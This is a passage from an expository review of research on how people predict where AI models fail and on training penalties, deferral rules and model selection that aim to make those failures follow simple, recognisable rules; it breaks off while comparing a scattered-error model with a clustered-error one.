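Kelly and colleagues tested whether people think of an AI as having one general ability or a separate ability for each topic. They fitted both versions of the model and tested them on each worker's last four estimates. The version with separate abilities did better, assigning an average probability of about 18% to the worker's actual estimate, compared with 16% for the single-ability version and 8% for a random guess among the 13 possible scores. (These percentages are converted from the log-likelihoods in the paper.) People notice that an AI has strong and weak topics, but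 they expect its abilities to rise and fall together much more than a person's. They expected this even after feedback, and even though the AI systems' true scores varied between topics about as much as the human ones.

This suggests that users may struggle to find an error region by themselves. "Bad at video games" has a single condition, which every worker could see, and the workers received feedback on every set. Yet their estimates for the separate topics stayed too close to the AI's overall average. They had only four sets on each topic, however, and might have done better with more. The experiment also tested only knowledge of topics, because workers estimated how many questions the AI got right in a set and didn't have to say which ones it got wrong.

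Comparing these estimates with workers' self-assessments suggests that workers judged other people by starting from their own ability and adjusting it. In the best-fitting model for AI, workers' beliefs about the AI were independent of their beliefs about themselves. Workers who thought they had done badly on a set also lowered their estimate for another person, but hardly changed it for the AI.

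### Generalising from one answer to the next

Users of a general-purpose language model can't test it on everything they might ask, so they infer from a few answers where else it will succeed. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these inferences the human generalization function. It takes a question and the model's answer, and returns the person's belief about whether the model will get another question right.

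These inferences matter because they affect which questions people give the model. An ordinary benchmark tests every model on the same questions, but when users choose the questions, a model that is better on every question can have a worse record in use. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that can both do arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. Users correctly conclude that the first is only good for arithmetic, but they trust the second with all mathematics, including the single-variable calculus it fails at.

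Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. The weaker model gets 100 questions and answers them all correctly, while the stronger one gets 300 and answers 200 correctly. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, both models score 100 and are equally useful. If a wrong answer loses four times as much as a right one gains, as in the assembly-line game, the weaker model still scores 100, but the stronger one scores −200. The extra ability does harm only because mistakes are heavily penalized and users overestimate how far it extends.

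To study how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues asked online participants how likely a language model was to answer a given question correctly. They then showed the participants how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, which cover school and professional subjects as well as puzzles designed to be hard for language models. The survey did not name any model.

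A pilot survey showed that for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. For example, people learn little about a model's arithmetic from seeing it answer a question about a sitcom. The researchers therefore ran the survey in seven stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used more of those pairs in the next stage. Including a final round for testing, they collected 18,972 examples.

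Vafa and colleagues then tested how well various methods could predict whether people would revise their estimates. The final round provided 492 pairs of questions, each with at least eight responses, and a pair counted as changing beliefs if most of its responses showed a change. A method given only whether the model's answer was right reached an AUROC of 0.60. Adding whether the two questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69. BERT, which was also given the text of the questions, reached 0.81. GPT-4 reached only 0.64 with ten examples in its prompt, although they note that other prompts might have done better.

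So people's inferences are regular enough for a small model to learn. The 0.81 is probably inflated, though. Two-thirds of the test pairs came from the 1% that the selection method rated most likely to change beliefs, and the rest came from the 1% it rated least likely, so the test left out the pairs in the middle, which would be harder. BERT also selected the pairs, which may have given it an advantage over the other models.

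Wrong answers affected people more than right ones. For random pairs of questions, BERT predicted that people would revise their belief 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Difficulty seemed to matter too. In one example, a right answer to an easy question about colour did little to change people's expectations about a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer made them more likely to revise those expectations.

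Finally, Vafa and colleagues compared these beliefs with the real answers of eight language models. They scored each pair of questions by

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 if the model got the second question right and 0 if it did not, and *b* is the person's belief that it would, as estimated by BERT. The weight α reflects how costly mistakes are. A user with weight α should rely on the model only when her belief is at least α/(1 + α), so α = 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50% and α = 99 to one of 99%. Five of the eight models scored as follows, with higher scores being better.

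| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca (7 billion) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 ranked first of the eight models at the 50% threshold but last at 99%, where the much weaker Alpaca ranked first. Vafa and colleagues attribute this to false confidence, because people who see more good answers from a capable model also come to trust it on questions it will get wrong. For example, Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) correctly worked out an economic quantity, which made people more confident that it could do a basic sum, but it got the sum wrong.

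The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. At the 99% threshold, the score consists almost entirely of people's average doubt about the questions that the model gets wrong. The scores of GPT-4 and Alpaca imply that people would have given both models slightly more than a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, differing by only a percentage point or two. The estimate is based on 500 sampled pairs and on BERT's predictions of people's beliefs. Vafa and colleagues also divide each score by the total weight of the questions, so making fewer mistakes barely improves a model's score at high thresholds, and GPT-4 could have the worst score in the last column while giving users the fewest wrong answers.

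All eight of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so their ranking is out of date. The finding that people generalise mainly between related questions is more likely to last, and this habit may lead people to make wrong predictions. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that language models' performance varied widely between prediction tasks drawn from the same dataset, and that subject area did not explain the differences. A user who saw a model do well on one such task would have little reason to trust it on another, even if the two looked similar.

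### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

Dreyfuss and Raux offer a simple account of how people generalise. People assume that an AI has some level of ability, that tasks have some level of difficulty, and that what is hard for humans is hard for the AI. They call this last assumption human projection. If *δ*ᴴ is a task's difficulty for people and *δ*ᴬ its difficulty for the AI, the difficulty that a person attributes to the AI is a mixture of the two:

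λ*δ*ᴴ + (1 − λ)*δ*ᴬ

where λ is the degree of projection, between 0 and 1. Two predictions follow. People should expect the AI to do worse on tasks that humans find harder. They should also learn most from surprises, so that failing an easy task does the most damage to the AI's reputation and solving a hard one does the most good.

To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for people did not predict whether ChatGPT would fail. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for schools and measured each problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. The version of ChatGPT available in August 2023, based on GPT-3.5, solved 82% of the problems. It failed about a fifth of them at every level of difficulty, so it did worse than people on the easy problems and much better on the hard ones.

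In the main experiment, 911 participants forecast ChatGPT's success on ten problems each, and another 222 forecast the success of a randomly chosen person. For every additional percentage point of people who failed a problem, forecasts fell by about two-thirds of a point for a person and a third of a point for ChatGPT. The forecasts for ChatGPT should not have fallen, because it solved around 80% of both the easiest and the hardest problems. Participants gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest and 65% on the hardest.

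Their average forecast for ChatGPT was 80%, which is almost exactly right, so a test of overall expectations would not have revealed any error. The skill score reveals one on the hardest problems. On these problems, a forecaster who always said 80% would have an expected Brier score of 0.16, while one who always said 65% would score 0.1825, a skill score of −0.14. People would have predicted these results better if they had ignored difficulty.

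The weaker slope for ChatGPT might mean that people project only part of human difficulty onto AI. Dreyfuss and Raux found that it might also reflect a belief that machines are better at mathematics in general. Among the most optimistic tenth of participants forecasting a human's answers, the slope was about the same as for ChatGPT. The design may have made projection stronger than it would be in ordinary use, because participants had to solve each problem themselves before forecasting, so its difficulty was fresh in their minds.

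The second prediction also held. Participants forecast ChatGPT's success on a hard problem, learned whether it had solved a different problem, and revised their forecast. Success on a hard problem raised forecasts about 13 points more than success on an easy one, according to the fitted slope. Failure on an easy problem lowered them only about 5 points more than failure on a hard one. This small effect fits Anthis and colleagues' finding that people bid almost the same for a tool whether it failed on easy tasks or hard ones.

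A further experiment tested whether people still project human difficulty onto an AI after seeing how it performs. Participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and saw after each choice whether it had worked. People succeeded on 78% of the problems marked blue and 23% of those marked green, while the AI succeeded on 66% of each. The best policy was therefore to use people for blue problems and the AI for green ones. Someone who projects human difficulty onto the AI will find this hard to accept, because they would expect an AI that beats people on hard problems to beat them on easy ones too.

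Half of the participants dealt with an AI that had a name and appeared to type its answers, and half with a plain "black box". At the end they chose who should handle a final set of problems. With the humanlike AI, 34% gave it all the problems and 55% chose the best policy, compared with 15% and 73% with the black box. The problems' colour was easy to see, had only two values, and marked exactly where the AI was worse than a person. Many participants still missed this pattern after 60 rounds, and more missed it when the AI seemed human. Each group had fewer than 60 participants, and the difference in optimal choices was only just significant (*p* = 0.046).

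Dreyfuss and Raux also studied a real chatbot that answers parents' questions, showing about 900 current or expectant parents some of its useless answers. One group saw answers that a person who misunderstood the question might have given, such as advice on where to fit a car seat when the parent had asked which brand to buy. The other group saw equally useless but stranger answers, more like responding to that question with advice on baby food. Of the parents who saw the stranger answers, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Dreyfuss and Raux regard the stronger reaction to strange answers as a mistake because the chatbot's answers are mostly good. But the parents had little evidence of that, so avoiding the chatbot may have been sensible.

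People can sometimes predict AI errors well. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites studies in which people could often predict when and how a system would misclassify an image, since poor light or a half-hidden object makes recognition harder for both people and machines. It is sensible to start by assuming that an unfamiliar system will struggle where people do, but this becomes a problem when users keep assuming it despite evidence that it is wrong.

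### Assessors as a benchmark

When people predict a system's successes and failures poorly, either the failures follow no pattern or they follow one that people have missed. A test with only human forecasters can't distinguish these two cases. It can help to test an assessor, a separate model trained to predict whether another model will succeed on a given input, on the same cases. If the assessor predicts them well, the failures follow a pattern that people missed. If it predicts them poorly, a pattern may still exist. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defined unpredictability by the best possible predictor, and the assessor may be far from the best.

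Pacchiardi and colleagues built PredictaBoard to test language models and assessors in pairs. The assessor predicts whether the language model will answer a question correctly, without seeing its answer. The benchmark measures the share of questions a user can give the model while keeping errors below a chosen limit, when the assessor decides which questions to reject. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this share the predictably valid region, and they use it to avoid rewarding a model that always fails.

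For the system with 1,000 cases and 50 errors, an assessor that recognises the bad group can meet an error limit of 2% by rejecting those 100 cases. The remaining 900 contain ten errors, or 1.1%, so the predictably valid region is 90% of the cases. An assessor that gives every case a 95% chance of success can only accept everything or reject everything. Accepting everything gives a 5% error rate, which is over the limit, so the region is empty.

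The first results were poor. Pacchiardi and colleagues paired 41 language models with 12 simple assessors, which used numerical summaries of each question's text. On a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, most of the assessors did little better or worse than chance. The best reached an AUROC of about 0.7 and a skill of about 0.15 on Winkler's scale. With a 20% error limit, the better pairs could handle a good share of the questions, but that share fell sharply at 10% and was close to zero at limits below 5%. Assessors did even worse on a benchmark other than the one they were trained on.

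People may predict a model's performance no better than assessors do. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2024 online challenge run by the researcher Nicholas Carlini, in which people barely beat random guessing when they forecast GPT-4's performance. But the challenge used different questions from PredictaBoard, so we can't tell from the two results whether people or assessors forecast better.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) got much better forecasts by rating what each question demands. They wrote 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding what other people believe. Each scale runs from 0 for no demand to 5 or more, with examples for every level. A further rating measures how hard the answer is to guess. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on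 all of these, and its ratings agreed well with people's.

The same scales measure a model's ability, which is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale and its ability there is only 2. This gives the user a reason for the failure in words she might use herself.

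To make the forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate assessor on the ratings for each of 15 language models. When the test questions came from the same tasks as the training questions, the average AUROC was 0.84, and the stated probabilities were off by only about one percentage point on average. A language model trained to make forecasts from the full text of the questions did equally well on AUROC. The assessors trained on ratings did better on unfamiliar material. Their AUROC fell to 0.81 on new tasks, compared with 0.79 for the trained language model, and to 0.75 on new benchmarks, where the alternatives fell much further. The decline on new benchmarks was largest for models that reason step by step.

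Comparing 0.84 with PredictaBoard's 0.7 would be misleading, because Zhou and colleagues pooled questions from 20 benchmarks, some easy and some very hard, and a predictor can raise its AUROC just by telling the easy benchmarks from the hard ones. The models they tested were also weaker than current ones, and they say their collection had too few extremely difficult questions to challenge the best models of the time. Later researchers have used the scales for other purposes. *Scales++* (2025), for example, uses them to choose smaller sets of test questions.

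Even so, the result shows that there was a good deal of regularity in language models' failures that could be described in terms people understand. It doesn't show that people could use this regularity to predict failures. The assessor combined 19 ratings for every question, while workers in the assembly-line game did worse as soon as they had more features to consider. To apply the scales, a user would also have to rate each question herself or have a machine do it.

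A fair comparison would give people and assessors the same questions and limit one assessor to features that people can see. If that assessor does well and people do badly, users could learn to do better, or someone could tell them the pattern. If the limited assessor does badly while one with full access does well, the failures follow a pattern that users can't see, and more practice won't help.

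## Training objectives that favour a simple error region

If people predict failures better when the failures follow a short rule, a developer can try to make training produce failures of that kind. Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest loss, a number that goes up with the model's mistakes. The developer can add a second number that goes up with the complexity of the error region:

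total loss = task loss + λ × (complexity of the error region)

The added term is a parsimony penalty. Its weight λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a simpler error region, and at λ = 0 training is unchanged. Bansal and colleagues called for this kind of term in 2019 and acknowledged that the methods still needed work. They cited as precedents their own compatibility loss, which discourages an updated model from making new errors, and tree regularization, which makes a neural network's predictions simpler but does not directly address its errors.

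### A price for every condition

Suppose a model has to say which of ten defects each object on an assembly line has. The objects are red or blue, square or round, and small or large, which makes eight equally common kinds. With ten possible defects, a user who knows that an answer is wrong still doesn't know which answer is right.

Model A gets 80% of small red squares and 80% of large blue circles wrong, and everything else right. Model B gets every red square wrong, large or small, and everything else right. If the task loss is the error rate and complexity is the number of conditions (literals) in the shortest rule, the two models compare as follows.

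| | Error rate | Shortest rule | Conditions | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 0.8 × 2/8 = 20% | small, red and square; or large, blue and round | 6 | 0.20 + 6λ |
| **Model B** | 2/8 = 25% | red and square | 2 | 0.25 + 2λ |

Model B has the lower total when 4λ is more than 0.05, so when λ exceeds 0.0125. λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for each condition removed from the rule. At 0.0125, this is 1.25 percentage points. The formula doesn't determine the right value of λ, which depends on how fast users learn and how much their mistakes harm them.

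### Why training can't use this formula as it stands

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent. They calculate how a slight change to each of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) would affect the loss, then adjust all the weights in the direction that lowers it. This works only if small changes to the weights change the loss.

Gradient descent can't minimise the error rate directly. A tiny change in the weights almost never turns a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse, so the error rate stays flat and gives no direction for adjusting the weights. Developers therefore use a smooth substitute, usually the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. That probability rises or falls slightly when the weights change, even if the answer stays the same.

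The number of conditions in a rule is equally hard to optimise directly. It takes only whole-number values, and finding the shortest rule for a set of errors is itself a search problem, so training needs a substitute for this measure too.

Bansal trained classifiers to maximise a team's expected payoff and encountered both flat losses and misleading substitute losses. The assumed user accepted the classifier's advice when it was confident enough and otherwise solved the case herself. A classifier with random starting weights was unsure about nearly every case, so the user would have ignored it, and small changes to the weights made no difference to the payoff. Bansal therefore started from a classifier already trained for accuracy.

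The smooth substitute, expected payoff, gives credit for confidence. On hospital mortality data, a linear classifier's expected payoff rose from 0.694 to 0.760, while the payoff from its actual right and wrong answers fell from 0.800 to 0.765. Bansal found the same kind of mismatch with an exhaustive search on two-feature versions of the data, so poor optimisation can't be the whole explanation. A parsimony penalty would need a substitute for error and another for rule length, and either could improve while the quantity it stands for gets worse.

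### Tree regularization

The closest thing to a working substitute for rule length comes from Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*. They wanted neural networks whose predictions a doctor could work through by hand. Few people can do that with a network, but most can do it with a small decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. So they penalised networks whose predictions only a large tree could reproduce:

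1. Run the network on a set of training inputs and record its yes-or-no predictions.
2. Fit a decision tree to those predictions and prune the branches that don't help. The tree imitates the network, so the correct answers play no part in this step.
3. Count how many questions each input passes on its way through the tree, and take the average. If the tree asks "Is it red?" and then, for red objects only, "Is it square?", blue objects take one question and red ones take two, for an average of 1.5.
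4. Train a second, smaller network to estimate this average from the first network's weights.
5. Add λ times the estimate to the loss and continue with gradient descent, retraining the second network every so often.

Wu and colleagues chose average path length over the total number of questions because some accurate trees handle most cases with short paths and need a long branch only for a few unusual ones.

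Step 4 is needed because fitting a tree gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The second network, called a surrogate, is smooth, so it provides one. But its input is the first network's entire list of weights, often thousands of numbers, and each training step supplies only one example of a list of weights and its path length. Wu and colleagues created more examples by fitting trees to randomly generated networks and measuring the path lengths. They also discarded old examples as training moved on, because a network's early weights are a poor guide to its later behaviour. When they retrained the surrogate only once every 25 passes through a set of speech recordings, training took only slightly longer than with an ordinary penalty, averaging 2,191 seconds per pass rather than 2,116.

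They tested the method on speech from 630 people and on the records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis and 53,236 patients with HIV. For comparison, they trained networks with two standard penalties that keep weights small. When the imitating trees were equally short, the tree-regularized networks usually predicted better than the comparison networks. The gain in AUROC was 0.05 to 0.1 on the sepsis data with paths of 2 to 10 questions, and 0.03 to 0.15 on one of the HIV outcomes with paths of 10 to 15. The tree-regularized networks also predicted better than decision trees trained directly on the data. The imitating trees' predictions matched those of their networks on 81% to 93% of test cases, depending on the outcome.

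These comparisons hold simplicity fixed, so they don't show that a model can be made simpler without losing accuracy. A network that predicted which patients would need a ventilator reached an AUROC of 0.88 only with paths of 60 questions, too many to work through at a bedside. Combining it with a simpler statistical model brought this down to 28. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, accept that on some problems any strong penalty will raise the error rate a lot. They therefore let experts divide the inputs into familiar groups, such as surgical and non-surgical patients, and favour a small tree within each group.

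A readable tree can help an expert find suspicious predictions. A sepsis specialist looked at the tree for deaths in hospital and noticed that it gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk of dying, and some young patients with organ failure a low risk. But he needed his medical knowledge to see that these predictions were odd.

Simpler predictions can come with more complicated errors. In one of Wu and colleagues' demonstrations, a network has to separate the points above a U-shaped curve from the points below it. Under a strong tree penalty, the network replaces the curve with a few horizontal and vertical lines. Those lines are easy to describe, but the new errors fall between the lines and the curve, so describing where they occur requires describing both the lines and the curve.

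### Fitting the tree to errors

In principle, only step 2 has to change. The developer labels each input by whether the network got it wrong and fits the tree to those labels. The penalty then grows with the number of questions needed to decide whether to trust the network. A tree for Model B's errors takes 1.5 questions on average, compared with 2.5 for Model A's, so the penalty would favour Model B, as intended.

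The original method needs only inputs, because the network supplies the predictions. An error tree also needs the correct answers, for cases outside the training data. A large network can memorise its training data and make almost no mistakes on it, so a tree fitted to that data would simply predict that the network is never wrong. Once held-out cases have been used to guide training, the developer needs another set to check the result.

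A more serious difficulty is that the shortest tree may belong to the least predictable model. For example, a Model C might get a random 20% of every kind of object wrong. No question about colour, shape or size would help to predict its errors, so a tree fitted to them would reduce to "never wrong", which is correct 80% of the time and has no conditions. If the penalty depends only on tree length, Model C would score better than both A and B at any λ above zero.

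To prevent this, the developer can add a charge for cases where the rule gives the wrong forecast of success or failure. If μ is the weight of that charge, the loss becomes

total loss = error rate + λ × conditions + μ × (share of cases the rule gets wrong)

The last column of this table uses λ = 0.0125, the price at which A and B tied, and μ = 0.5.

| | Error rate | Conditions | Cases the rule gets wrong | Total, length charge only | Total, both charges |
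|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 20% | 6 | 5% | 0.275 | 0.300 |
| **Model B** | 25% | 2 | 0% | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| **Model C** | 20% | 0 | 20% | 0.200 | 0.300 |

Model B scores better when both penalties are applied. The penalties correspond to the two properties of an error region that Bansal and colleagues singled out, parsimony and stochastic errors. The example suggests that training for parsimony without also penalising stochastic errors would be a mistake.

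A limited literature search found no experiment that trained a network with a penalty of this kind. *Accountable Error Characterization* (2021) describes a partly related method, which trains a neural network to classify the sentiment of texts, runs it on a second labelled dataset, and fits another classifier to its successes and failures using features that people can understand. Using the results in training was still work in progress, and the aim was to find new training examples that would make the network's errors fewer rather than simpler. Bansal's work on team payoffs did change the training, and Bansal described it as a first step towards simpler and less random error regions. But it assumed a user who relied on the classifier's stated confidence rather than on a rule about the case.

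### Asking people which model is simpler

Path lengths and condition counts are guesses about what people find simple. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, measured it directly. They start from a standard statistical formula for choosing a model *M* given data *X*:

maximise *p*(*X* | *M*) × *p*(*M*)

The first factor measures how well the model fits the data. The second, called the prior, measures how much the developer favoured that model before seeing any data. The negative logarithm of the product is a loss plus a penalty, so a prior that favours simple models has the same effect as the term with λ. Lage and colleagues got the prior from user studies. They showed people a model and a case, asked what the model would predict, and timed the answer. Models that people could work through faster got a higher prior.

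User studies are too slow to run at every step of training, so Lage and colleagues trained their candidate models first. For each of two datasets, one about whether mushrooms are poisonous and the other about income, they trained 500 decision trees in varied ways and kept those above an accuracy threshold. People then tested one model at a time. After each test, a statistical procedure used the untested models' similarity to the tested ones to estimate how they would do, and picked a promising one to test next.

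People answered faster over ten rounds, and practice alone didn't seem to explain all of the improvement. The search chose a tree with few questions and short paths for the mushroom data, and one that used few features for the income data. No single measure of length would have led to both choices. In simulations, Lage and colleagues also found that measuring the right kind of simplicity on a few cases could work better than measuring the wrong kind exactly, so a small user study may be more useful than an exact count of conditions.

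The participants were machine learning researchers. A pilot with online workers gave results that varied too much between people to be worth the cost. The method can also handle neural networks, by fitting small trees to the network's behaviour around each case, but the participants saw only decision trees.

Lage and colleagues mention that error detection could replace response time. People would predict whether a model is right about a case, and their skill at this would become the prior. This would have an advantage over an error tree, because people can only use what they see and understand, but it would be much slower. Lage and colleagues' participants had the model's decision tree in front of them and could answer at once, but someone who must learn an error region from experience may need dozens of rounds per model, and what she learned about one model would confuse her about the next.

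### Handing over by rule

Users don't have to discover the error region if the system passes the difficult cases to them. Under an approach called learning to defer, developers train a classifier together with a "rejector", which decides for each case whether the classifier or the person should answer. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) gives the loss as

Σᵢ [(1 − *s*ᵢ) × (model's loss on case *i*) + *s*ᵢ × (person's loss on case *i*)]

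where *s*ᵢ is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if the model keeps it. The model's mistakes count only on the cases it keeps, so training can neglect cases that the person handles well and work on the others. Since *s*ᵢ is another yes-or-no quantity, gradient descent needs a substitute for this loss too. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, supplied one that is smooth and, with enough data, leads to the same solution as the original. They tested it on photographs, offensive language and chest X-rays, partly with simulated experts.

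The handed-over cases can still be hard to recognise. According to *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025), existing methods use the model's own uncertainty or a trained classifier to choose which cases to hand over, and either can produce a very complicated boundary. The person then can't tell which cases will be hers until they arrive.

With a rule-shaped handover, the developer would restrict the rejector to a short rule about visible features, such as "the person handles all red squares". A worker would know in advance which objects to handle, and a manager would know how many people to hire. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) comes fairly close to this by studying classifiers and rejectors that are both halfspaces, so the system hands over a case when a weighted sum of its features passes a threshold. This rule is geometrically simple, but people can't add up thirty weighted features in their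 heads. The paper also allows for a cap on the share of cases that go to the person. A rule-shaped handover would need the same cap, because a short rule can easily cover half the work.

Model B compares better with Model A if a person takes over the two kinds of object that each model has trouble with. With either model, she handles a quarter of the objects and the model gets all the others right. Model A's lead of five percentage points came entirely from the small red squares and large blue circles that it got right, and the person now handles those herself. Model B is then no less accurate than A and has the simpler rule, so it scores better at any λ above zero.

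The developer could also start with the cases that users already distrust. Bansal gives the example of Tesla drivers who learn to override the Autopilot driver-assistance system in sun glare or on certain roads. He proposes a loss that stays constant wherever users would override the model, so that training would ignore errors there and concentrate on the cases where people rely on the model. Bansal didn't test the idea, and expected the flat regions of the loss to make training even harder.

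### Choosing among finished models

A developer can train many models in the usual way and then pick one with simple errors, a step that doesn't need gradients. When two models are about equally accurate, Bansal and colleagues recommend the one whose errors are less random. They would sometimes accept slightly lower accuracy too, if the developer expects the drop in users' mistakes to make up for it. The choice between Models A and B is of this kind.

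*Towards Accountable AI* (Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz, 2018) provides a suitable tool: decision trees fitted to the failures of a system that writes captions for photographs. Online workers listed what was in each of 1,000 pictures and judged whether the caption would satisfy a visually impaired user. The trees showed which combinations of contents went with bad captions. In pictures of kitchens, for example, captions often failed when somebody was standing, apparently because the system wrote "standing" where people preferred a more specific word such as "cooking". Nushi and colleagues built the trees to help engineers find faults in one system, and did not use them to compare models.

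To choose among models, a developer would fit a tree like this to each candidate's errors on held-out cases, discard the candidates whose errors the tree predicts badly, and choose the remaining one with the smallest tree. This works for any model, including one the developer bought and can't retrain. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, the models that passed the accuracy threshold differed a good deal in how easily people could follow them, which suggests that candidates will often differ enough for this choice to matter.

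But there may be no candidate with simple errors. The captioning system's errors followed patterns, though not ones that fit in a short rule. Workers found 57.8% of its captions satisfactory, so always predicting "satisfactory" would have been right 57.8% of the time. A single decision tree based on the contents of the pictures was right 59.7% of the time. Nushi and colleagues raised this to 75.6% by sorting the pictures into 30 topics and fitting a tree to each, but a user would have to remember 30 trees. Some of the improvement came from the sorting itself, because 80% of baseball captions were satisfactory and only 59% of kitchen ones.

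A developer who compares many models may also choose one whose errors fit a simple rule only by chance. A model that is wrong on 5% of 1,000 held-out cases makes only 50 errors, and among a hundred such models, a few will have errors that fit such a rule by luck. The developer should fit the trees on one set of cases and check the chosen model's rule on another. Nushi and colleagues point out that a tree tends to leave out features closely related to ones it has already used, so even a rule that passes this check may be one of several short descriptions of the same errors, some of which may suit users better than others.

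### How the penalty can backfire

All of these methods reward simplicity, and a model can make its error region simpler by failing more often. The table compares four hypothetical models, each of which always fails on the objects named in the first column and never on anything else. Bold marks the lowest total in each column.

| Fails on | Error rate | Conditions | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.6 |
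|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small red squares | 12.5% | 3 | **0.155** | 0.725 | 1.025 | 1.925 |
| Red squares | 25% | 2 | 0.27 | **0.65** | 0.85 | 1.45 |
| Red objects | 50% | 1 | 0.51 | 0.70 | **0.80** | 1.10 |
| Everything | 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **1.00** |

As λ rises, the objective selects models that fail more often, from one that fails on an eighth of the objects to one that fails on all of them. Each newly selected model fails on every object the previous one did, plus an equal number of others. The user's only gain is a shorter rule for predicting the failures.

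Counting rules rather than conditions would remove most of this problem. "Small red squares" and "red squares" are one rule each, so the more accurate model always scores better, while Model A is still penalised for having two rules. In the assembly-line experiments, a second rule lowered workers' earnings but extra conditions did not, which also favours counting rules, though the experiments may not have held Marvin's accuracy constant.

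The penalty for badly predicted cases has a similar fault. Suppose red squares make up 25% of objects and a model gets 60% of them wrong, so it errs on 15% of all objects. The rule "wrong on red squares" then mispredicts the other 10%, the red squares the model gets right. If μ is 2, this model scores 0.15 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.35, plus the penalty for length. A model that gets every red square wrong scores only 0.25 plus the same length penalty. Training would therefore turn correct answers into wrong ones to make the failures more consistent. The developer can prevent this by keeping μ below 1, because at 1 a correct answer that breaks the rule adds as much to the score as an error. With a handover rule the problem doesn't arise, because the model's answers inside the region no longer count.

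If a classifier with only two possible answers were wrong about every young patient with low blood pressure, the developer could reverse its answers for those patients and be right every time. The worst region a careful developer would leave in place is therefore one where the classifier does no better than a coin toss. Such classifiers, including those that predict readmission, will always have somewhat random errors inside their error regions, even if the developer trains for regions where the classifier always fails.

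The penalty can also produce a simple rule that users can't apply. The caption system's object detector reported a cat in 20% of the pictures, though only 3.8% contained one, and a report of a cat was one of the better signs of a bad caption. An engineer can use that signal, but a user looking at a picture with no cat in it can't. Trees that used the system's internal confidence scores were right 67.8% of the time across all the pictures, compared with 59.7% for trees that used what people saw in them. So if a developer allows the error tree to use any feature, it will probably use hidden ones. Restricting it to features people can see solves this, but then errors that depend on hidden features will look random, and the penalty for badly predicted cases will rise.

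Finally, the error region may move when the inputs change. Suppose that Model B actually fails on shiny surfaces, and that in the factory where the developer trained it, all the red squares were shiny and nothing else was. The rule "wrong on red squares" would then describe its errors perfectly. If a new supplier sends matt red squares and shiny blue circles, workers who follow the rule will override good advice about the squares and accept bad advice about the circles. The developer could not have foreseen this from the penalty or the held-out data, because in both, being a red square predicted the errors as well as being shiny did. To catch the change, someone would have to keep checking the model's answers on new objects, including kinds that are safe according to the rule.

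## The accuracy cost and when it pays

A developer who trains a model to have a simpler error region has to decide how much accuracy to give up. The answer depends on how harmful a wrong decision is, how burdensome an override is, and how many of the model's errors its users catch.

### When to accept advice

The 80% threshold in the assembly-line game follows from its payoffs of 4 cents for a right accept, −16 for a wrong one and nothing for an override. If *p* is the probability that the advice is right, accepting it earns on average

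4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents

This is above zero only if *p* is more than 80%. A worker should therefore override advice that she thinks is 75% likely to be right.

The same reasoning works for any payoffs. Let *g* be the gain from accepting right advice, *l* the loss from accepting wrong advice and *c* the cost of an override. Accepting pays when

*p* > (*l* − *c*) / (*g* + *l*)

In the game, an override costs nothing (*c* = 0), so the threshold is 16/20, or 80%. If an override cost 6 cents, perhaps because the worker had to stop the line, the threshold would fall to 10/20, or 50%. It makes sense to rely on less reliable advice when doing the work by hand is expensive.

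Here *p* is the chance that the model is right about a given case. A user who can't tell which cases the model is more likely to get right can rely only on its average accuracy, so she should accept all of its answers if that accuracy is above 80% and none if it is below.

### Two models compared

Suppose a developer can offer either of two models. The scattered model is 95% accurate, and its errors follow no pattern that users can see. The clustered model is 90% accurate, and the 10% of cases it gets wrong are exactly those in a region users can recognise.

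A user of the scattered model accepts every answer and earns 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 16 = 3.0 cents a case. A user of the clustered model overrides it in the region where it fails, accepts the rest and earns 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 cents a case, which is a fifth more even though the clustered model makes twice as many errors.

This assumes that she applies the rule perfectly. The table shows what happens if she doesn't.

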